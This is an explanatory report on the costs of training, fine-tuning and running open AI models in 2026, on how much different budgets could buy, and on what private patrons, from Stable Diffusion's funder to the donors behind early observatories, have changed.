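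The number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from general formulas that such a run would need about 2.5 million. Much of the saving came from the design, a mixture of experts, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Pretraining compute is roughly:

FLOP = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

Apertus-70B, an open model from Swiss public universities, was trained on about as much text as DeepSeek's model but uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists its training at about 6 million GPU-hours, a little over twice DeepSeek's.

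DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 chips spent about 198 hours on a forerunner, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours on R1 itself, and that creating example answers took another 5,000 GPU-hours:

GPU-hours = 512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000

Newspapers reported the cost of R1 as $294,000, which assumes a price of $2 per hour of chip time. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the base model cost about $6 million more. The $294,000 also excludes earlier experiments with a smaller model on older chips.

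### Arcee's $20 million

Arcee AI, an American start-up of about 30 people, gave a much broader figure for Trinity Large, an open model it released in January 2026. In an announcement quoted by Interconnects, the company put the cost of four models over six months at $20 million, including compute, salaries, data, storage and operations.

VentureBeat and The Decoder both attributed the whole $20 million, nearly half of all the money Arcee had raised, to a single 33-day training run. The run is very unlikely to have cost that much. It used 2,048 of NVIDIA's B300 chips, or about 1.6 million GPU-hours, so $20 million would mean paying over $12 an hour per chip. Even in late November 2026, B300s rented for $10.85 an hour.

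Trinity Large has about 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told Lambert that the team had aimed to match the base version of GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model from mid-2025, and was happy with the result. The Decoder describes a later reasoning version as strong on agent tasks, which involve many steps and the use of tools, but weaker on general reasoning.

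### Nobody has published a cost for Kimi K3

Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips, tokens or GPU-hours it used to pretrain Kimi K3, according to an analysis by Tencent Technology. For an earlier model, Kimi K2, a figure of USD4.6 million has been widely repeated. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, reports that chief executive Yang Zhilin called that figure unofficial. Yang said the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

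K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, 2.8 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. If Moonshot trained on as much text as DeepSeek, with equally efficient chips, the FLOP formula gives a rough cost of $16 million for K3's final run at $2 per chip-hour, or $31 million with twice as much text. Tencent Technology credits the design with nearly 2.5 times the training efficiency, so the true cost could be well below either estimate.

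In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with more post-training. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the strongest open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights in November.

| Model | Stated cost | What the figure covers | Who stated it | Ability on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, March 2026 | $48 | One run on rented H100s | Karpathy | Matches GPT-2, from 2019 |
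| Puro-2B, August 2026 | $6,890 | Final pretraining run, at $0.31 per GPU-hour | The Tsinghua team | Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 2024 |
| EngGPT2, 2026 | about €500,000 | Final run, including post-training | Engineering Group | Level with older open models of 8 to 16 billion parameters |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | $5.58 million | Final run, at $2 per GPU-hour | DeepSeek | Reportedly close to the best models of the time |
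| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | $294,000 | Reasoning training only, on top of V3 | DeepSeek | Rival to American reasoning models |
| Trinity Large, January 2026 | $20 million | Compute, staff, data and operations for four models | Arcee | Near its target, an open model six months older |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | none | | | Rival to the best American models |

### What the headline figures leave out

Most of these sums exclude trial runs. The fullest public record of trial costs is for Ai2's Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues counted the chip time for everything that went into two sizes of the model, each with an instruction-following and a reasoning version. The table prices that chip time at $2 an hour.

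| Work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1.49 million | $3.0 million |
| Development | 6.85 million | $13.7 million |
| Generating training data | 4.87 million, on different chips | $3.2 million to $9.7 million |
| Total | | $19.9 million to $26.4 million |

The final runs took up 18% of the time spent on training and development. The data work is harder to price. Ai2 generated artificial training examples on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD chips, and Morrison and colleagues count each half of a chip as one GPU. Each half draws about a third of an H100's power, so $2 an hour is probably too high a price for it. The lower figure in the table is based on a price reduced in proportion to power, which is crude but probably closer. With the data work included, the final runs made up 11% to 15% of the computing cost, which excludes salaries.

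Trials took up 68.5% of the chip time in pretraining and over 91% in every stage of post-training. A single post-training run takes little chip time, but each stage brings its own decisions about data, rewards and settings that the team has to test. In Ai2's earlier and simpler pipeline, development took only about half of the total.

Published prices for fine-tuning are therefore the most likely to mislead a patron. If a final post-training run accounts for only 9% of the compute behind it, the full cost is about 11 times the price of that run. Ai2 is a research institute that publishes its findings, so it may run more experiments than someone who only wants a working model.

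Commercial developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, they estimate 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, each over a year that ended in 2025. Both companies disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026.

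For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to the models released in the year starting one quarter later, since a company pays for a model some months before releasing it. They estimated the FLOP used for each model and converted it to dollars with the Epoch AI formula given earlier. They repeated the calculation with 50,000 draws of plausible values to account for uncertainty. In most draws, the rent was between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour and pretraining utilisation was in the range given earlier. Each draw applied the same rent and utilisation to all the models, so errors in either value do not average out across models.

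The estimates have wide error bars, and MiniMax's are the most problematic. The video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training spending and may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models. The article also gives two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The difference matters because halving utilisation doubles the estimated cost of a run.

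Final runs account for a minority of spending under any of these assumptions. At the central estimates, total research compute costs four to ten times as much as the final runs. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

### How many experiments can a latecomer skip?

If catching up takes fewer experiments than leading, followers should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. Denain and Wu found only weak evidence of this in the three companies they studied. MiniMax has the largest share for final runs, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax drew over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

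Arcee is a better example of how much a small team can borrow from published research. Atkins says his team spent about two months choosing a design from papers, favouring methods that a reputable laboratory had already used. They adopted a new optimiser, Muon, largely because Moonshot had trained its Kimi K2 model with it. Lambert said that Ai2 would have wanted serious evidence of its own first. Arcee also left out 8-bit arithmetic and another promising technique to limit how many new things could go wrong at once.

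Arcee prepared for Trinity Large mainly by training two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, on 512 H200s for about 30 and 45 days. Those two runs used roughly 920,000 GPU-hours and Trinity Large used 1.6 million, so Trinity Large accounted for over 60% of the total for the three models. Its share of all the project's computing is lower, because that total leaves out smaller trials, whose GPU-hours Arcee has not disclosed, and the data work, much of which was done by a specialist company, Datology. The share is still probably far above Ai2's 18%.

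Some problems had no published solution. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the first large runs on B300 chips. Early versions of the training software did not fully support the chips, and later versions ran more slowly on them. Atkins adds that results from small experiments do not always hold at full scale.

Small experiments may also be getting cheaper because AI agents can now run them. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports that a month of research on computer models of cells, with agents doing much of the work, cost $7,703. GPU time at $2 an hour accounted for $4,040 of that, and most of the rest paid for the language models behind the agents. A patron could afford many such campaigns, but the findings would still need to be tested on a large model.

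The Tsinghua team released Puro-2B's data, code and settings, so a latecomer can repeat the run and skip almost all the experiments behind it. But this only produces a model that anyone can already download for free. Repeating a run makes sense mainly for somebody who wants to change it, perhaps to add a language or remove dangerous material from the data, and each change makes some of the experiments necessary again.

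As a rough guide, a patron who closely copies a published recipe might spend one and a half to two times the cost of the final run on compute. A patron trying to improve on existing models should expect to spend four to ten times that cost. The lower range is a guess based mostly on Arcee.

### What four budgets could buy in late 2026

| Budget | Training from scratch | Starting from published weights |
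|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | A model of 2 billion parameters, about as good as similar models from 2024 | A small model that is good at one narrow task |
| $1 million | A model of a few billion parameters, useful but well behind the best open ones | A large open model adapted to a language or field, or given one round of reasoning training |
| $20 million | A large model, probably a year or more behind the best open ones | A version of a leading open model that may beat the original in its chosen field |
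| $500 million | One model that could compete with the leading open ones, if the patron can hire a strong team | A leading open model with more post-training than any patron is likely to need |

With **$10,000**, a patron renting H100s could complete the cheaper Puro-2B run for about $8,200, leaving only about $1,800 for mistakes. Fine-tuning gives more for the money. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model, at about $4,500. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an online research agent that cost about $1,700 to train, against more than $30,000 for a comparable earlier one. The saving came mainly from more detailed feedback on each attempt, which let the model finish training in 140 steps instead of 1,900. These prices cover only successful runs, and a patron without an experienced engineer would probably also pay for several failed ones.

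A patron with **$1 million** could train a small model from scratch or improve a much larger one. *Puro-2B* estimates that repeating the training of SmolLM3-3B, a fully open model from Hugging Face, would cost $719,000. SmolLM3-3B averages 65.9 on the Tsinghua team's tests, eight points more than Puro-2B, at about a hundred times the cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that adapting Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama to Southeast Asian languages took about 76,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $210,000 at $2.74 an hour. R1's reasoning training would cost about $400,000 at that price. Most patrons who want a capable model and don't object to somebody else's pretraining data should fine-tune an existing one.

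The obvious precedent for a $20 million budget is Arcee's Trinity Large. Arcee already had staff who had spent years post-training models for customers, so a patron without a team should expect a weaker model. The GPU hours published for DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $7.6 million at October's H100 rental price, leaving around $12 million for trials, data and salaries. Either model would be well behind K3.

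The same money goes further on K3.1 Pro, if a patron can handle its size. K3's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, which would fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so even small experiments are expensive. If the cost of reasoning training scales with the parameters used per token, one round would cost 2.8 times as much as R1's, or about $1.1 million. Trials at Ai2's rate would bring the total to about $12 million. Companies already work this way. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a Kimi model.

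A patron with **$500 million** could pay for more than twice the yearly research compute of Z.ai or MiniMax. Renting 10,000 H100s, the ATOM Project's minimum, would cost about $240 million a year. If the patron spent $300 million on compute and put 10% to 23% of it into the final run, that run would cost $30 million to $70 million, as much as or more than the rough guess for K3. The patron could therefore plausibly produce a model near the top of the open ones, but talent may be a tighter limit than money, and the patron would have to raise the sum again for the next generation. The closed frontier would remain out of reach, because a single frontier run could use up most of the budget before any experiments.

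## What patrons of AI have changed so far

Patrons have so far paid for an image generator, a large stock of chips, research grants and several laboratories. They have most affected who has capable AI through one of those laboratories, DeepSeek. In 2026 DeepSeek raised several times as much from outside investors as from its founder.

### Stable Diffusion and the $600,000 training run

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded Stability AI in 2020. One of his smallest gifts was $9,000 to $10,000 for LAION, a volunteer group that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, helped start. *LAION Roars*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the volunteers searched a public archive of web pages for images with written descriptions. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each description matched its image, and kept the pairs with high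 scores. The largest collection, LAION-5B, held 5 billion pairs and cost roughly $10,000 to assemble. Google used LAION's data for its image generator Imagen.

Stability used 2 billion of those images to train Stable Diffusion. University researchers in Munich had already published most of the design, so the company's main contribution was computing power. According to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, the team used 256 A100 chips for roughly three and a half weeks (about 150,000 GPU-hours), which Mostaque valued at $600,000, or $4 per GPU-hour. At the October 2026 price of $1.35, the same hours would cost about $200,000. Mostaque guessed that OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the better model at the time, had taken about a million GPU-hours.

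Stability published the weights in August 2022. People could run the model on a home graphics card with 5.1 gigabytes of memory, without the limits on sexual and violent prompts that Stability applied to its own web service. By March 2024 the company counted over 150 million downloads of its models.

Stability could not pay for its computing out of its own income. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reports that the company had fallen behind on its bills to Amazon's cloud service while Mostaque was raising money from family, friends and "anybody who would listen to him". The investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million round that closed in September 2022, and Stability paid the overdue bills. But compute costs kept climbing, and the company was giving its models away while it looked for revenue elsewhere. It also lacked the multibillion-dollar cloud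 deals that OpenAI and Anthropic had. It tried to raise another large round in 2023 and failed. Coatue demanded that Mostaque resign that October, but he held a majority of the votes and stayed until March 2024.

Mostaque was a patron only until the investors arrived, and perhaps only partly, since friends and family were already contributing. But he released the model in that period, and people who had already downloaded it kept their copies despite Stability's later troubles.

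### Nonprofit laboratories, and one that changed

After OpenAI declined to publish GPT-3's code in 2020, independent researchers on the chat service Discord started EleutherAI to build an open alternative, and in early 2023 they formed a nonprofit. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts EleutherAI's budget at under $3 million a year. Its funders included the foundations Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network and the companies Hugging Face and Stability AI.

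Stella Biderman, who seeks funding for EleutherAI, turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if the group gave up its nonprofit status. EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models, because others with bigger budgets do. It studies how models make decisions, and maintains training datasets and software that many other researchers use. Companies have hired away its staff at three or four times their pay.

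Foundations ask Biderman how they can know that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI". Donors gave OpenAI about $137 million in its first four years as a nonprofit, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk. The charitable mission helped with hiring, and nine of the first ten researchers it approached accepted much lower salaries than Google or Microsoft would have paid. In 2019 OpenAI restructured to take investors' money, and it published much less afterwards. Its donors had helped create one of the companies that people now want patrons to counterbalance. A patron who funds a laboratory without keeping control or binding it to publish can't be sure that it will stay open.

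Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014 and endowed it with $125 million. It has stayed a nonprofit and has so far kept to his purpose since his death. Ai2 publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights, which is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full data recipe that the accepted definition of open source AI requires. Ai2 also builds tools with no large market, such as one that detects illegal fishing and another that tracks wildlife.

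### DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer, and used its money to start DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek took no outside investment for three years, during which it published the weights of V3, R1 and a series of successors. With no customers or investors to satisfy, Liang could decide alone what to build and whether to publish it.

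That arrangement ended in 2026. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised around 50 billion yuan in June at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Liang was the round's largest backer, investing around 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion). He told investors that DeepSeek cared only about work that makes models more intelligent.

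A much larger round followed in October. The investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the largest contributors, and says the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom also took part. The new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, which the round valued at about 615 billion yuan ($92 billion).

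These figures allow a rough estimate of who owns the company. Outsiders invested about 30 billion yuan in June at a valuation of 400 billion, which gave them 7.5%. The October round would have diluted that to about 6%. Outside investors would then hold around 23 or 24% in total, leaving about three-quarters to Liang, his businesses, staff and anyone else who held shares before June. Liang almost certainly keeps control. But outsiders put in about 135 billion yuan in 2026, nearly seven times as much as Liang, so DeepSeek is now a company with a dominant founder rather than a patron's laboratory.

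It is too early to say whether DeepSeek will keep publishing its best models. Mozilla records that in August, between the two rounds, DeepSeek raised its output price by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first list-price increase by any major open developer. Anyone may run the published weights and undercut that price, so open release still limits what DeepSeek can charge.

### Chips for rent and grants for researchers

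Jed McCaleb made his money in cryptocurrency. By October 2023, Voltage Park, a company owned by his nonprofit, the Navigation Fund, had bought 24,000 H100 chips worth $500 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Non-profit linked to Stellar co-founder Jed McCaleb invests $500M in AI chips*. The company planned to rent the chips to other businesses and give all its profits to the nonprofit. It had more than twice as many chips as the ATOM Project's minimum for a laboratory competing in open models.

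Voltage Park planned to sell computing rather than give it away. During a shortage, 24,000 extra chips help start-ups that can pay but can't find a supplier, but not a university group with no money. The nonprofit could use the profits for grants, but the chips themselves would widen access no more than those of another commercial supplier.

McCaleb also co-founded the Astera Institute, which has committed more than $1 billion over the coming decade to AI systems modelled on the brain. If it spends the money evenly, that is about $100 million a year, roughly Ai2's budget. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) argues that commercial funding goes mostly to making transformers larger, which leaves other approaches unexplored. He expects brain-inspired systems to learn from far fewer examples and to plan further ahead.

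This comes close to what Rob Reich means by "discovery". It could also greatly help developers with small budgets, because a method that needs much less data would make training cheaper. But Astera is promising open science from a research programme that may not produce anything competitive for years, if ever.

Andy Konwinski's $100 million for the Laude Institute has produced visible results sooner. *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now* (Konwinski, 2025), the institute's launch statement, describes two main programmes. "Slingshots" gives fast grants and practical help to early research, and "Moonshots" is intended to support multi-year laboratories in fields such as health care. Laude is also the anchor funder of a new computing laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley.

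The first Slingshots project, a collaboration with Stanford researchers, was Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. It went from an idea to a standard industry test in 126 days. Amodei cited it when Anthropic released Claude 4, and developers still use its successor to compare open models with closed ones. For a small sum, Laude changed how the industry measures this skill, but the leading companies gained at least as much as anyone outside them, which is a mixed result for a funder that wants to make them less dominant.

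### What each kind of purchase changed

| What the patron bought | Examples | Effect on who can train | Effect on who can release | Effect on who can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Mostaque and Stable Diffusion | Small, mostly through LAION's data | Anyone could adapt and republish it | Large: a home computer was enough |
| Chips for others | McCaleb and Voltage Park | Some, for customers who pay | None | Almost none |
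| Researchers' time | Laude, Astera, grants to EleutherAI | Shared data, software and tests help everyone, including the leaders | None directly | Small |
| A whole laboratory | Liang and DeepSeek, Allen and Ai2, OpenAI's donors | Large: new teams, and sometimes published methods | Large, for as long as the laboratory publishes | Large for DeepSeek, and for OpenAI as a paid service |

Stable Diffusion is the best value in the table for giving many people access to a capability, but it would be harder to repeat today. In 2022 a $600,000 training run produced a model close to the best image generators in the world, while the same sum in 2026 buys a language model far behind the frontier. A similar success would need a young field where the best systems are still cheap, perhaps a branch of science.

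Paying for researchers' time has changed little about who can release a model, but the results last. Nobody can take LAION's list of images or Ai2's recipes away from people who already have them, and a new team can use both. This supports Stasenko's preference for publishing methods.

Patrons had the largest effects when they funded whole laboratories. OpenAI, Stability and DeepSeek each came near the frontier in their field and then took investors' money, in 2019, 2022 and 2026 respectively. The laboratories that stayed nonprofit, Ai2 and EleutherAI, don't compete at the frontier. This is probably because each generation of models costs more than the last. Even Liang, whose $3 billion is the largest personal investment among these cases, took money from outside investors within three years of starting.

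### How much of the credit belongs to patrons?

Companies made most of the leading open models of 2026. A list by Tunguz (2026), an investor, includes three that were released or announced within five days in July. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 a day later, and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 19 July. Amazon followed with Ergo in December. Moonshot was worth about $30 billion in June, so even the start-ups are far larger than anything most patrons could fund.

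Chinese companies also lead in use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google that month as the developer receiving the most requests. OpenRouter handles only a fraction of AI use, and its customers are probably more willing than most to switch models.

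States have produced fewer of the top-ranked models, though theirs have often been more open. Switzerland's public universities trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

One way to estimate the patrons' effect is to compare the best open models with and without theirs. At the end of 2025, when Liang and High-Flyer still paid for everything at DeepSeek, its V3.2 model scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. Alibaba's best open model of that year scored 145.8 and Moonshot's 145.6. Those gaps are well within the margin of error, so the best open model would have been about as good without DeepSeek. By December 2026 the best one was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would still rank first if every patron's model were removed.

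This underrates patrons in at least one way, because DeepSeek's published methods spread. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, closely on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek may also have encouraged other companies to publish, since R1 brought it worldwide attention. Tunguz's chart of user ratings shows closed models far ahead in 2023 and open ones close behind for nearly a year after R1, until closed models pulled away again in early 2026. The timing is consistent with DeepSeek having helped open models catch up, but several companies were improving theirs then anyway.

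A patron who publishes a new general model now also competes with many others. Interconnects notes that many more developers offer open models than closed ones, and calls adoption "brutally concentrated". Most new open models, even good ones, therefore attract few users.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

The gap between open and closed models limits what a patron can get by starting from published weights. In late 2026, estimates of this gap ranged from about two to ten months.

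In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. By this method the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

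Averages over a longer period are higher. Epoch AI found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in an estimate from October 2025. Mozilla got 4.4 months by a different route, using measurements of how long a task models can finish half the time. It estimated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and that the length closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months:

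lag = 5.5 months × log2(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla's fit also shows open models doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed models in about eleven months. This projection is unreliable because a single strong closed release can widen the gap again.

The lag also depends on the subject tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber security and about seven on a visual test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two cyber estimates differ partly because AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, while Epoch AI's figure is for the later GLM-5.3.

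*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. The obvious explanation is that developers of open models tune them harder to public tests, perhaps without meaning to. Closed developers can do this too, but developers who are behind have more to gain from matching the leader's headline score. A patron should probably add a few months to any lag estimated from public benchmarks.

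The trend also depends on the measure. The LessWrong post found the gap smallest around R1's release in January 2025, but by Raschka's method R1 was 130 days behind at release, twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro. Because tests change, SemiAnalysis divides recent years into eras and judges models by the benchmarks that mattered in each. All these methods compare released models, so they miss whatever the leading companies have built but not yet released.

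A patron who starts from K3.1 Pro begins only a few months behind, instead of waiting one to four years as in the earlier $5 million example of training from scratch.

### Building on someone else's model

A small patron can use fine-tuning and distillation to get from the longer wait to the shorter one. The patron trains an open model further on examples of the work it should do better, and a stronger model (the teacher) can write those examples.

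With an open teacher, the new model (the student) can learn more from each word. When a model writes, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Training the student to match all these probabilities means making this quantity small:

loss = − sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and a close synonym 20%, the student learns in a single step that both are reasonable and how reasonable each is. A closed service usually returns only the finished text, so the student sees only the chosen word at each position and needs many more examples to learn the same thing. Published weights therefore make distillation more efficient and let anyone do it without the teacher's owner being able to cut off their access.

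The examples themselves are cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the model's price as $10 per million output tokens. At that price, 100,000 worked answers of 5,000 tokens each (500 million tokens) would cost a patron $5,000. Checking the answers and running the training trials would probably cost more.

Larger followers save in the same way, though it's hard to say by how much. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a hundred times EngGPT2's total but about an eleventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative. GPT-5 came out almost six months earlier and scored only two points higher. Better methods could explain much of the difference in computing, and the K2.5 figure leaves out the computing used to train any model K2.5 may have learned from.

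Fine-tuning remains an option only while companies such as Moonshot keep publishing models, so it expands the group that can release a useful model much more than the group that can train one from scratch.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

The memory a user needs to run a published model is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

K3 uses only a small share of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but which ones it uses varies, so all of them normally have to stay in the chips' memory. Users can shrink the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes its answers somewhat less accurate.

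| Storage per parameter | Size of K3's weights | H100s needed to hold them | Rent per day at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | $4,600 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | $2,300 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | $1,200 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text being processed. A more practical choice is a single server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, which have a combined memory of about 2.3 terabytes and could hold the 4-bit version with space to spare. At late November's rent of $10.85 per chip-hour, the server would cost about $2,100 a day, or $760,000 a year. Serving the public costs far more. Lambert guessed $100,000 a day for a somewhat smaller model.

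For most people, buying access is cheaper than running the weights. For $2,100 a day, a customer could buy about 210 million output tokens of K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's price, not counting input charges. Running the model themselves makes financial sense only for heavy users or those who can't send data to anyone else.

Smaller models reach many more people. Mozilla calculates that the best model that can run on one server is ten points below the top score on a leading capability index, and the best that fits on one chip is 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A patron who wants many people to use a model on their own computers should probably pay for a good small one.

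Even then, hardware is only one obstacle. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a problem with open models, and roughly a quarter each named security, maintenance and difficult setup. Developers also put open models into finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla blames on poor tools rather than weak models. A patron could fund better tools fairly cheaply, and they might widen use more than another model would.

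### New fortunes in AI shares

The next patrons may come from the AI companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that Anthropic's and OpenAI's listings will create the world's largest charitable organisations.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each owns about 240 million, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports:

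7 × 240 million shares × $83 × 80% ≈ $112 billion

One founder's part of that, about $16 billion, would rent 10,000 H100s for more than sixty years at October's price. It would also cover a serious attempt at a leading open model every year for decades if costs stayed the same, though they won't. At the frontier, however, the whole $112 billion would cover less than three years of compute at Anthropic's late-2026 rate of spending.

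The pledges are not binding. Anthropic's filing, quoted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates, amounts or recipients. Their value also depends on the share price, which fell by about a tenth between the first day's close and the following Monday. Apart from these pledges, Anthropic has given 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, to a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The company, rather than a patron, will decide how the fund spends them. Employees have separately pledged perhaps $23 billion more, which the company will match with up to three shares for each one given.

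Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and many will become millionaires when they sell their shares. Some know how to train a model, which Allen and McCaleb had to hire people to do. A few colleagues could pool their gifts to pay for a project the size of Arcee's.

So far there is little sign that this money will go to open models. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes nonprofits in global health, animal welfare and poverty relief preparing for it. One precedent is the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, created Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, mainly to global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Its support for EleutherAI was a very small part of that total.

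The donors also have a reason not to fund open rivals. After giving away 80%, each founder would still own about $4 billion of Anthropic, and the shares set aside for charity keep their value only while customers pay for closed models. Many of the donors also agree with Amodei that releasing the weights of the most capable models is risky. Research into safety, evaluation and small open models fits both their interests and their views, so any of this money that goes to AI seems more likely to fund that work.

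Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did. Many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November for most of theirs.

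## What patrons did for science before AI

Rich people paid for research long before AI. Their money sometimes funded work that no government, university or company would support, but at other times it mostly added to work already under way. The better-documented cases give some idea of when a private fortune changes who can do science.

### Observatories that Congress would not pay for

In 1825 President John Quincy Adams proposed a national observatory, and Congress strongly opposed it. American astronomers relied on private donors for most of the next century. *The Long Space Age* (MacDonald, 2018), a history by a NASA economist, lists 40 American observatories and endowments from 1820 to 1940. MacDonald measures each by its share of the economy at the time and finds that 96.6% of the money came from private sources.

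Early donors gave small amounts. In 1843 Cincinnati's astronomical society sold memberships at $25 each and bought the third-largest lens telescope in the world, which left no money for research. From the 1870s, single wealthy donors took over. James Lick, then the richest man in California, left $700,000 (17.5% of his estate) for a telescope better than any yet made. It opened in 1888 as the world's largest, according to Invention and Technology.

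MacDonald converts these sums into 2015 dollars in two ways. One uses the change in production workers' pay, because skilled labour is the main cost of such projects. The other calculates what the same share of the economy would be in 2015, which gives much larger figures.

| Observatory | Main donor | Price at the time | 2015 dollars, by workers' pay | 2015 dollars, by share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
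| Lick, 1876 | James Lick | $700,000 | $188 million | $1.5 billion |
| Yerkes, 1895 | Charles Yerkes, a Chicago financier | $349,000 | $85 million | $400 million |
| Mount Wilson, 1910 | The Carnegie Institution | $1.45 million | $253 million | $775 million |
| Palomar, 1928 | John D. Rockefeller's charities | $6.55 million | $386 million | $1.2 billion |

The astronomer George Ellery Hale raised the money for the last three. The Yerkes telescope was the largest refracting telescope in the world when it was completed, and Palomar's, finished in 1948, was the largest telescope of any kind until 1976.

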